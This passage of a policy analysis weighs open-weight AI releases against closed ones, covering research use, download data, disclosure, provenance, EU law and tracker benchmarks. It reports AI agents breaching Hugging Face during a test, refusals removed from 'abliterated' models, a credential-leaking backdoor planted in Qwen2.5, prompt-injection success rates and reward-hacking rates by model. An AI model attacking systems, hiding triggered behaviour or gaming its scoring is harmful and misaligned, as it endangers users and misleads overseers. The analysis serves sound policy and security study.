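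MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail. The reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. His argument is stronger for very large models such as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters and needs hardware that few people own. The argument is weaker for small models and for attackers who can rent computers abroad, which is why he also calls for cooperation with China. Reviewing American developers' models before publication would avoid much of this difficulty, because a model that failed would never become public.

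The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to get both more open releases and more testing. The institute, a free-market think tank, worries that developers increasingly depend on Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies release open models too irregularly for other businesses to plan around them. The companies releasing these models want Congress to exempt them from some competition law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, companies that used the exemption would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

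An independent evaluation would address the main weakness of holistic judgment, which is that the developer alone decides whether its model is safe enough. But a release schedule puts pressure on the evaluators to approve each model on time. The institute also wants the releases to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives. If they also beat those alternatives at hacking, each one will add marginal risk. The institute accepts that the range of models both useful enough and safe enough to publish may be narrow. The agreement would therefore have to let a company keep its exemption when a model fails the evaluation. Otherwise, a company that found a serious danger would have a financial reason to play it down.

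## What open release achieves

Blocking a release prevents any harm the model would have added, but also any good it would have done. Advocates of open release say it advances research, spreads AI more widely, increases competition, helps people defend against attacks, and lets people adapt models to local needs. To test any of these claims, an evaluator must decide what to measure and what to compare it with.

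| Claimed benefit | What to measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Findings that depended on having the weights | The same study done through a hosted service |
| Wider adoption | How many people regularly use the model, and what they gain | The hosted or older open model they would otherwise have used |
| Competition | Prices, and how easily customers can change supplier | The same market before the release |
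| Defence | Time taken to investigate and stop attacks | Hosted models, including those reserved for vetted defenders |
| Local adaptation | Accuracy on the local task | The best hosted model on that task |

A benefit counts in favour of openness only if a closed or more restricted release would not have produced it. If an open model saves a doctor an hour a day and a hosted one would have saved her 50 minutes, only the other ten minutes count as a benefit of openness.

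### Research that needs the weights

The most careful evidence concerns research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked what researchers do with open models that they could not do with closed ones.

They chose eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers. They discarded papers that merely mentioned a model or only prompted it (sent it text and studied its replies), because researchers can prompt closed models too. Of 557 papers, 258 had used a model in a way that required its weights, or 242 after removing duplicates that appeared under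 two families.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a hosted service? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing a model to run on weaker hardware | 27% | No |
| Other changes to the model | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

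The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. The baseline for fine-tuning was OpenAI's service, which in June 2025 let customers upload up to 512MB of data, choose one of three training methods and adjust a few settings, but not look inside the model. Most of the fine-tuning papers needed more than that. Some didn't state how much data they used, so Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the service would have been enough.

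They also reviewed about 200 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the models in 129 of these papers, and had prompted them in every case. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's service. In one of these, fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so even some research on removing safeguards does not require access to model weights.

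The study is good evidence about which kinds of research openness makes possible. It can't show how much research would be lost without open models, because it included only papers that needed the weights. Some of those researchers would have found another way to answer their question, or a different question worth answering. The advantage of open weights also changed during the study, growing when OpenAI halved its upload limit and shrinking when it added two training methods. Research on hosted models carries a further risk, since a company can withdraw the version tested and nobody can then repeat the work.

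Much of this benefit came from fairly small models. GPT-2, released in 2019, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. In 2022 university researchers used it to demonstrate a faster way of processing long texts, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method. Most of the other models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.3. A developer could therefore support a lot of research without publishing its most capable model. However, small models can't be used to study behaviour that appears only in the strongest ones.

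### Adapting a model to a particular field

Several papers in the CSET sample compared an adapted open model with a leading closed one, which is the right baseline for judging local adaptation. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry, and one of the models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another group merged a general model with a biology model, and the merged model roughly matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical tests. That is not a gain in accuracy over the closed model, but a hospital might still prefer the open one for privacy.

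These results go out of date as closed models improve. A chemist choosing a model today would have to repeat the comparison, and might find that the latest closed model does better without adaptation.

### What downloads count

Evidence of adoption comes mostly from download counts. A download is any request for a model's files, whether from a person or an automated program. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Its figures build on data that Lambert first gathered for the ATOM Project, which promotes investment in open models.

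In one count, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The total, 2.04 billion, was six times that of a year earlier. The same source gives a figure of more than 3 billion for all the models it tracks, so the totals are approximate. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama with 476 million.

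These shares depend heavily on which models the count includes. Lambert and Brand estimate that Chinese models received about 62% of downloads in the year to March 2026, while the Manhattan Institute put the share at 41% for nearly the same period. The most likely reason for the gap is that Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and many small specialised models.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Software companies run automatic tests that may download the same small model repeatedly, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all downloads. But a large company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Hugging Face's counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

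To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

A model's download score is the number of times people and programs downloaded it in a given period after its release, divided by the number for the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. Adjusting for age and size makes it easier to compare a new large model with an old small one, but the score still measures only downloads.

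OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, measures use more directly by counting the text that models process. Its data cover only the ten most used open models each month. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text processed by this group. By August, none of Meta's models made the list, although Llama remained the second most downloaded family. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within about a month of its release but barely registered in downloads. Usage and downloads both show the rise of Chinese models, which reached 72.7% of OpenRouter's total, but the strong correlation that Lambert and Brand maintain exists between the two measures doesn't hold for every developer.

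Even a perfect count of users would not measure how much they gained. Suppose a company pays £100,000 a year for a hosted model and could run the newest open one for £60,000, including staff and hardware. Switching would save it £40,000 a year. But if an older open model would do the same job for £65,000, the newest release accounts for only £5,000 of that saving.

Evidence on competition has the same gap. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models lower costs and increase choice, and cites a January 2026 study that estimated they achieve more than 90% of closed models' performance. Open models that capable should force closed companies to cut prices. Showing that they do would require comparing those companies' prices before and after a similar open model appeared, while accounting for the falling cost of computing.

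### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

The best-known example of a defensive benefit comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

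The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, so the company did not have to send stolen credentials to anyone else. According to a later technical account from Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the model helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted instructions. OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to favor open models, confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun this work with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

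The case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during a real emergency, and that an open model can do the work instead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face reports finishing in hours what would usually take days, but that compares AI analysis with human analysis. The benefit of openness is the time saved compared with using a closed model that would do the work, and nobody measured that.

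Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. It had the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice, which a small hospital would not have. Its business also depends on open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) notes this when quoting the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." The company drew a more modest conclusion in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines, and added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

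### Whether restricted access would have worked

Closed models with vetted access were already available. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, and OpenAI restricted its specialised GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders the same month. Anthropic's programme was free and let approved professionals use Opus and Sonnet for legitimate security work that safeguards might otherwise block. Hugging Face did not state in its disclosure whether it had applied.

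Approval under Anthropic's programme might have got Hugging Face past some of the refusals, but it would not have kept the evidence in-house, because Anthropic required participants to let it retain their data. Applying during an attack would also have taken time, though AppSec Santa's writer was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. A later version of the programme has a tier for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis, so if the same attack happened now, an open model might offer less of an advantage than it did in July.

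A developer could also give the weights only to approved defenders. They would have the same privacy and freedom from refusals that Hugging Face had, while criminals would have to steal a copy or find a leaked one. But somebody would have to draw up the list of defenders, and although Hugging Face would probably be on it, a rural clinic or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might not be. The defensive case for public release therefore depends on how many defenders the list would miss, and how much the model would help attackers, who could also download it.

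### The July letter and its critics

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions on open models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at launch. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories a few days later, and by 3 August there were more than 270.

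The letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) claims that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control over their data. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find flaws and develop safeguards. It gives no measurements to support these claims. Many of its signatories would profit from wider use of open models. They include Nvidia, which sells the processors that run them, and Hugging Face.

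Critics reply that attackers gain the same tools. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards in open models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, said that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a name for such versions.

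Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply on the company's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with many of the letter's points on access, competition and control, and denied that Anthropic wanted a ban. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Like many of the signatories, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome.

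Much of the disagreement is about what attackers could use if a developer kept its weights private. Delangue argues that attackers already have agents that ignore safeguards, so open models help defenders catch up. The attack on his company is weak support for this. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the attacking models' refusals for a test. One of the models was unreleased, so ordinary criminals could not have used it. The attack also isn't evidence that open models help criminals, since no open model is known to have been involved.

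Willison worries that refusals in closed models may make everyone less safe, because attackers can switch to an open model while defenders lose time. He may be right about the refusals, but his argument assumes that capable open models are already available. It is therefore a better reason for companies with closed models to help defenders than for anyone to release an even more capable open model.

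Amodei's proposed tests would show what a model can do, but not whether it would help attackers or defenders more. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to people attacking a copy of a real system and to people defending it, then comparing how much each side improved. They would also have to count the time users take to install a fix, since attackers can exploit that delay, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

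### Comparing benefits with risks

Studies of open models usually measure either benefits or risks, and rarely compare both with the same alternative. For a fair comparison, let B be the expected benefit and H the expected harm, both over the same period and in the same units. The net effect of a release is

[B(release) − B(alternative)] − [H(release) − H(alternative)]

Suppose existing models already save defenders £8 million a year and help criminals cause £9 million of damage. A new open model would raise these figures to £10 million and £12 million. Compared with not releasing the model, release would add £2 million of benefit and £3 million of harm, a net loss of £1 million. An advocate could count the total benefit but only the added harm, and claim a net gain of £7 million. An opponent could count only the added benefit but the total harm, and claim a net loss of £10 million. Both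 would be measuring benefit and harm from different baselines.

The evidence on misuse and on research benefits also comes from different kinds of cases. Worst-case tests assume a capable adversary, while the CSET sample consists of highly cited papers, so comparing them directly would set the worst misuse against some of the most successful research. A fair comparison would weight both outcomes by how often they are likely to happen.

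Many benefits and harms of open release have no common unit. There is no obvious way to weigh a better chemistry model against a small increase in the chance of a pandemic, and the people who gain from one may not be those who suffer from the other. A lower price for running a model can be both a benefit and a harm. AISI found that open models made a simulated attack much cheaper, and the same saving is available to any company that tests its own defences.

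Cybersecurity is probably the easiest field to start with, because companies can often estimate the losses from an attack and the cost of responding. After each serious intrusion, investigators could record which models the defenders tried, whether any refused, whether vetted access was available and how long the work took. They could also record which model the attacker used, but often they won't be able to identify it, so the records would probably miss more of the harm than of the benefit.

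## Disclosure and responsibility for open models

Advocates of open release often say it makes developers accountable, since anyone can inspect what they have published. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai claim that outsiders can hold open-weight models to account in ways that are impossible with closed ones, because they can audit a model for flaws, compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, and attack it with the tools a real adversary would use.

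These are all forms of scrutiny, which is only part of accountability. An accountable developer must explain its decisions to others who can impose consequences. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an open model can publish the finding, but the developer usually doesn't have to respond. If the developer releases a corrected version, nobody has to install it, as Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge.

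### What weights reveal

Evaluators can answer some questions about a model with only its weights and enough hardware to run it, but they need other records to learn what the developer did and why.

| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| How does the model respond to a set of requests? | Weights and code to run them |
| How easily can someone remove its safeguards? | Weights and code to train them further |
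| Did the developer filter dangerous material out of the training data? | The data, or the filtering code and a record of what it removed |
| Could someone else repeat the training? | The data and the full training code |
| Did the developer test for misuse before release? | Dated evaluation records |
| Why did the developer consider the risk acceptable? | Its thresholds, and a record of who made the decision |

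Developers seldom publish the records in the last four rows. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in anything from a sentence to a whole section. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or any method of tracing copies. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a careless developer from a careful one that wrote little down. Transformer likewise complains that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations.

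Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith safety research. OpenAI encouraged such research on gpt-oss by offering $500,000 in prizes for previously unidentified flaws. However, Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it was unclear which flaws were already known and whether anyone had dealt with them. OpenAI also decided which findings counted as useful.

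### Four ways to grade openness

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI is a pass-or-fail test. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes according to which components the developer publishes under open licences. Only the framework treats openness as a spectrum, although Concordia AI and Z.ai describe both that way. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on 14 criteria, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose.

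| Instrument | What it requires or scores | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Weights, full code, detailed information about the data, and no restrictions on use | Pythia and OLMo passed the Open Source Initiative's trial of the definition; Llama 2 and Mixtral failed |
| Model Openness Framework | Lowest class: weights, architecture and basic documentation. Middle: adds training and testing code. Highest: adds the training data | A class for each model, which depends on developers reporting accurately what they released |
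| European Open Source AI Index | Data, weights, code, documentation, licence and access, each rated open, partial or closed | Research groups' models mostly do better than those of large companies |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it | IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26; the average was about 40 |

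The average score on the transparency index was 58 in 2024, but its researchers have since changed many of the indicators, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba do show that a company can publish weights and disclose little else.

IBM's Granite models show how much assessments can differ. IBM has the best score on the transparency index, but Granite is 71st of 123 entries on the list in Kalra (2025), which the European index updated in July 2026. The list appears to run from most to least open, since it begins with YuLan-Mini, which the index's staff call highly open, and ends with Lumo, which they call the least open. The two assessments may cover different versions of Granite, but they also measure different things. A company earns credit for transparency by carefully describing its training data, but it gets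 less credit for openness if nobody can download that data.

BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, ranks second on the European index, even though BLOOM's licence fails the Open Source Initiative's test. The index is probably more useful to someone studying how a model learned, but a company worried about its legal right to use the model should check the licence first.

None of the four instruments measures how dangerous a model is. A fully open model could have excellent documentation and still be very good at hacking.

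### "Open" as a marketing label

Critics call it open-washing when a company advertises a product as open but withholds much of what the word implies. Kalra's colleagues at the European index accuse Proton, a Swiss technology company, of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its assistant Lumo, whose underlying model the index lists as undisclosed. They also criticise OpenGPT-X, a German project, for falling short of its own claims.

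Calling a model "open source" can be misleading even when the company publishes its weights. Shivam writes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that companies campaigning against restrictions on open models in July 2026 often used "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. Open source software has a reputation for being easy to inspect because programmers can read its source code. Weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not tell anyone what data produced them. A company that calls an open-weight model "open source" gains some of that reputation without making the model equally easy to check.

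Some accusations of open-washing are harsher than the evidence justifies. The index's staff trace the practice to BERT, which Google marketed as open source in 2018. Google had no agreed standard to follow then, because the Open Source Initiative did not publish version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI until 2024. Calling a model open source while withholding parts of it is harder to excuse now, when a developer can call the model "open-weight" and list what it has withheld.

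### Who controls what

An open model may pass through several organisations before anyone uses it. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, recommends sharing responsibility among those who develop the model, modify it, host it and build applications with it.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests before release, documentation | Withdraw copies or see how people use them |
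| Modifier | Further training, merging or compression | Check how the developer trained the original |
| Hosting platform | Which files it offers and how it labels them | Test every upload thoroughly |
| Deploying organisation | Filters, access, human review and logs | Rely on the developer to pay for harm |
| User | Requests, and whether to act on the answers | See how others built or changed the system |

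Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model to write medical notes, and a hospital runs a compressed copy. The model leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a note, and a doctor who relies on the note prescribes penicillin. The fault could lie in the original model, the fine-tuning, the compression or the hospital's failure to have anyone check the notes.

With open weights, investigators could give the same recorded consultation to the original model, the start-up's version and the compressed copy, repeating each test because answers vary. If the first two versions almost always mention the allergy and the third often omits it, compression is the likely cause. The public can't run this comparison on a closed model whose provider has replaced the old version. But the test works only if the hospital kept the recording and everyone kept their model files. It also can't establish who should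 have noticed the problem.

The hospital may have to bear the cost alone. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, warns that organisations running open models themselves may have no promise from the developer to cover claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. It advises them to arrange human review and decide in advance how to handle liability.

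### Controls that pass to the customer

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that whoever runs an open model may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a hosted provider normally handles. On 16 October 2026, Scovetta (2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia for companies in this position in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance groups 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

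Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that companies keep protections they can change quickly around the model, such as filters, access limits and human oversight, because retraining the weights may take too long when a new threat appears. They also advise companies to watch for newly reported flaws and for changes to the sites that distribute the model.

Their most distinctive advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", or confirm where a file came from before testing what it does. A customer might not notice that someone has altered a copy, because changes that weaken a model's safeguards can leave it working just as well on ordinary tasks.

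An experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery shows why behavioural tests aren't enough. Its researchers used only a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. When the altered model ran inside a programming tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger were four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

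The guidance benefits its publishers, since Nvidia releases open models and both companies profit when customers run AI on their products. Customers can add filters, but they can't reconstruct safety tests that the developer never published. Making customers responsible for controls is therefore reasonable only if developers give them the information they need to choose those controls.

### Tracing where a model came from

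A digital signature is the simplest way to establish a file's origin. The publisher computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the code and check the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has changed even a single weight, the check fails. Nvidia signs the models in its NIM packages this way so customers can detect unauthorised changes. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record a missing signature as an open risk.

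A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer published, but not that the file is safe. If a developer trained a backdoor into the original, perhaps through poisoned data, the signature would still be valid. In the hospital example, the developer's signature wouldn't match the compressed copy, because compression changes the weights. The start-up, or whoever compressed the model, would have to sign the new version and record what it had changed.

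When there is no trustworthy signature, investigators can look for a fingerprint in the weights. A developer can deliberately add one, called a watermark, by training the model to respond unusually to a secret phrase or by adding a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression can make current watermarks undetectable. A determined criminal could also remove a watermark on purpose.

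Investigators can also compare two models' weights to estimate whether one descends from the other. Testing one pair takes little compute, but comparing 2,000 models with one another takes almost two million tests. A test that wrongly linked one in every thousand unrelated pairs would produce about 2,000 false links. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on models trained on another model's answers rather than built from its weights.

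Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way, for example without certain data. These proofs could let an outsider check a claim about filtering without seeing the data. They still require far too much computation for large models, and Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful only in niche applications.

Even a perfect tracing method would identify only the model, not the person using it. Holding that person responsible would also require other evidence, such as server logs or payment records.

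### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model four basic duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give necessary information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

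Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can fail the Open Source Initiative's test and still qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude from the exemption models that developers charge for and models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies with many users.

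The exemption frees open developers from the duty to inform companies that build on their models, which seems odd if openness is supposed to bring accountability. Lawmakers reasoned that open developers already publish much of this information, but Casper and colleagues' review suggests that many publish little about safety.

Models that pose "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft or tampering, and report serious incidents. Reporting may be difficult for developers of open models, since they often learn of an incident only if somebody tells them.

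The guidelines treat a modifier as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours, that would be roughly 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Someone could remove its refusals for a tiny fraction of that sum. So the rule covers a company that retrains a model extensively but would usually not cover a person who only removes its safeguards, though that person might still break other laws.

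The AI Act provides for fines but has no rules on who must compensate an injured patient. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under that directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open source software supplied outside commercial activity.

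If the hospital's patient sued under these rules, a court would have to decide whether fine-tuning or compression was a substantial modification. It might also have to decide whether a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is acting commercially, and whether weights without training data count as open source software. The patient would also need evidence of a defect. If an anonymous volunteer had compressed the model, there might be nobody to sue for the compression.

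### Independent tests after release

Outsiders can make up for some of the missing disclosure by testing models themselves. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker publicly compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, which cover how people could misuse a model, how well safeguards work and how the model behaves when it carries out tasks by itself.

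One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the attempts were independent, Nemotron's figure would mean about a 17% chance of success on each one.

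The pattern was less clear for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of reward hacking. The differences may depend more on how much each developer invested in safety training than on whether it released the weights.

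Gray Swan funds its own public tests and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It also does private work for AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. The poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron suggests that the partnership did not protect the company on that benchmark, but a partner could still influence which dangers the benchmarks cover.

Nvidia's influence extends beyond one tracker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses the list of risks from the October guidance in its safety index. Nvidia also expects to acquire Hugging Face. It would then publish open models, help define how others test them and own the main site that distributes them. Independent funding for some tests would make it easier to trust results that favour Nvidia.

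Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" among developers. The tracker could give a hospital a reason to reject a vulnerable model, and the developer may notice the lost customers. The hospital would also have to test the compressed copy it runs, which Gray Swan's scores don't cover. The tracker is less likely to help prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

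## How much influence participants have

Disclosure lets outsiders examine a developer's decision after it is made, but advocates of participation want outsiders to have a say beforehand. How much that say matters depends on decision influence, the extent to which participants' input can change a decision or did change one. A residents' board that can veto a city's software has influence even in a year when it approves everything, and a persuasive nurse can change a system's design without any formal power. An evaluator therefore needs to record both what participants had the power to change and what they did change.

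Measuring participants' influence requires comparing the final decision with the one the developer would have made alone. Suppose a company asks a panel to rank 30 possible rules for a chatbot, then adopts eight of the panel's ten favourites. The company could say that it followed the public 80% of the time. But if its earlier draft contained six of those eight rules, the panel added at most two. Outsiders can't check this unless the company publishes the draft.

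### Why attendance, representation and satisfaction are not influence

Counting the people at a meeting is easier than working out what they changed. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, wrote in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that when officials only ask for opinions, they measure participation by how many people come to meetings, take brochures home or answer a questionnaire.

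One of her examples comes from Providence, Rhode Island, where residents elected representatives to help plan a federal programme. Most of the representatives attended three to five meetings a week. One meeting was about where to put six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The city proposed four for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives objected, an official gave a long, technical explanation about land and costs, which most of the residents did not understand. Federal observers could see that the city could afford a fairer plan, but the representatives endorsed the original one, so their electoral mandate and excellent attendance did not change the outcome.

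Participants can also be satisfied without having had any influence. Arnstein describes residents who signed a proposal for a new service centre and proudly told their neighbours that they had taken part. A survey on the day they signed would probably have found them very satisfied. They realised only after the centre opened that it merely referred people to the same agencies across town, which now refused to see anyone without a referral slip.

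### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein ranked participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Her ladder has eight rungs, which she divided into three groups.

| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens manage the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions are made |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate with officials and make trade-offs |
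| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise, but officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials explain rights and options, usually without inviting a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials try to correct the participants instead of the problem |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials use a committee to win support for their plans |

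Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and citizens don't all want the same thing, nor do officials. Some practices could also belong on any rung. For example, a city might hire poor residents for their knowledge or to silence them.

Arnstein's ladder measures the power people can count on, which may differ from their effect on a particular decision. In Denver, planners thought poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood. The residents changed the plan, but they could not have insisted if the planners had refused. Arnstein classes this as consultation, only the fourth rung.

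### Fung's three dimensions

The political scientist Archon Fung proposed a different scheme in 2006. As Mushkani summarises it, Fung distinguishes forms of participation by who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they have. Researchers often call it the "democracy cube" because these three dimensions form the axes of a cube. A process can score high on one dimension and low on another.

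Arnstein's ladder mainly measures authority, so two committees with the same right to give advice would be on the same rung, even if one consisted of randomly selected residents and the other of the mayor's friends. Fung's scheme distinguishes between them because it also considers how participants are selected.

The way people communicate can also limit their influence. At a meeting in New Haven, officials put each part of a plan to a vote, asking, for example, who was in favour of a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents could vote, but they couldn't propose alternatives or weigh the clinic against anything else. Ranking exercises can have the same weakness. Delgado and colleagues point out that technical experts often choose the options, so someone who wants something else has no way to say so.

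### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale designed for AI, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. In those levels, control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. In the AI version, it passes from an authority that decides alone, such as a company, to a democratic process. The paper uses the example of a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

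| Level | Who decides on the rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it wishes |
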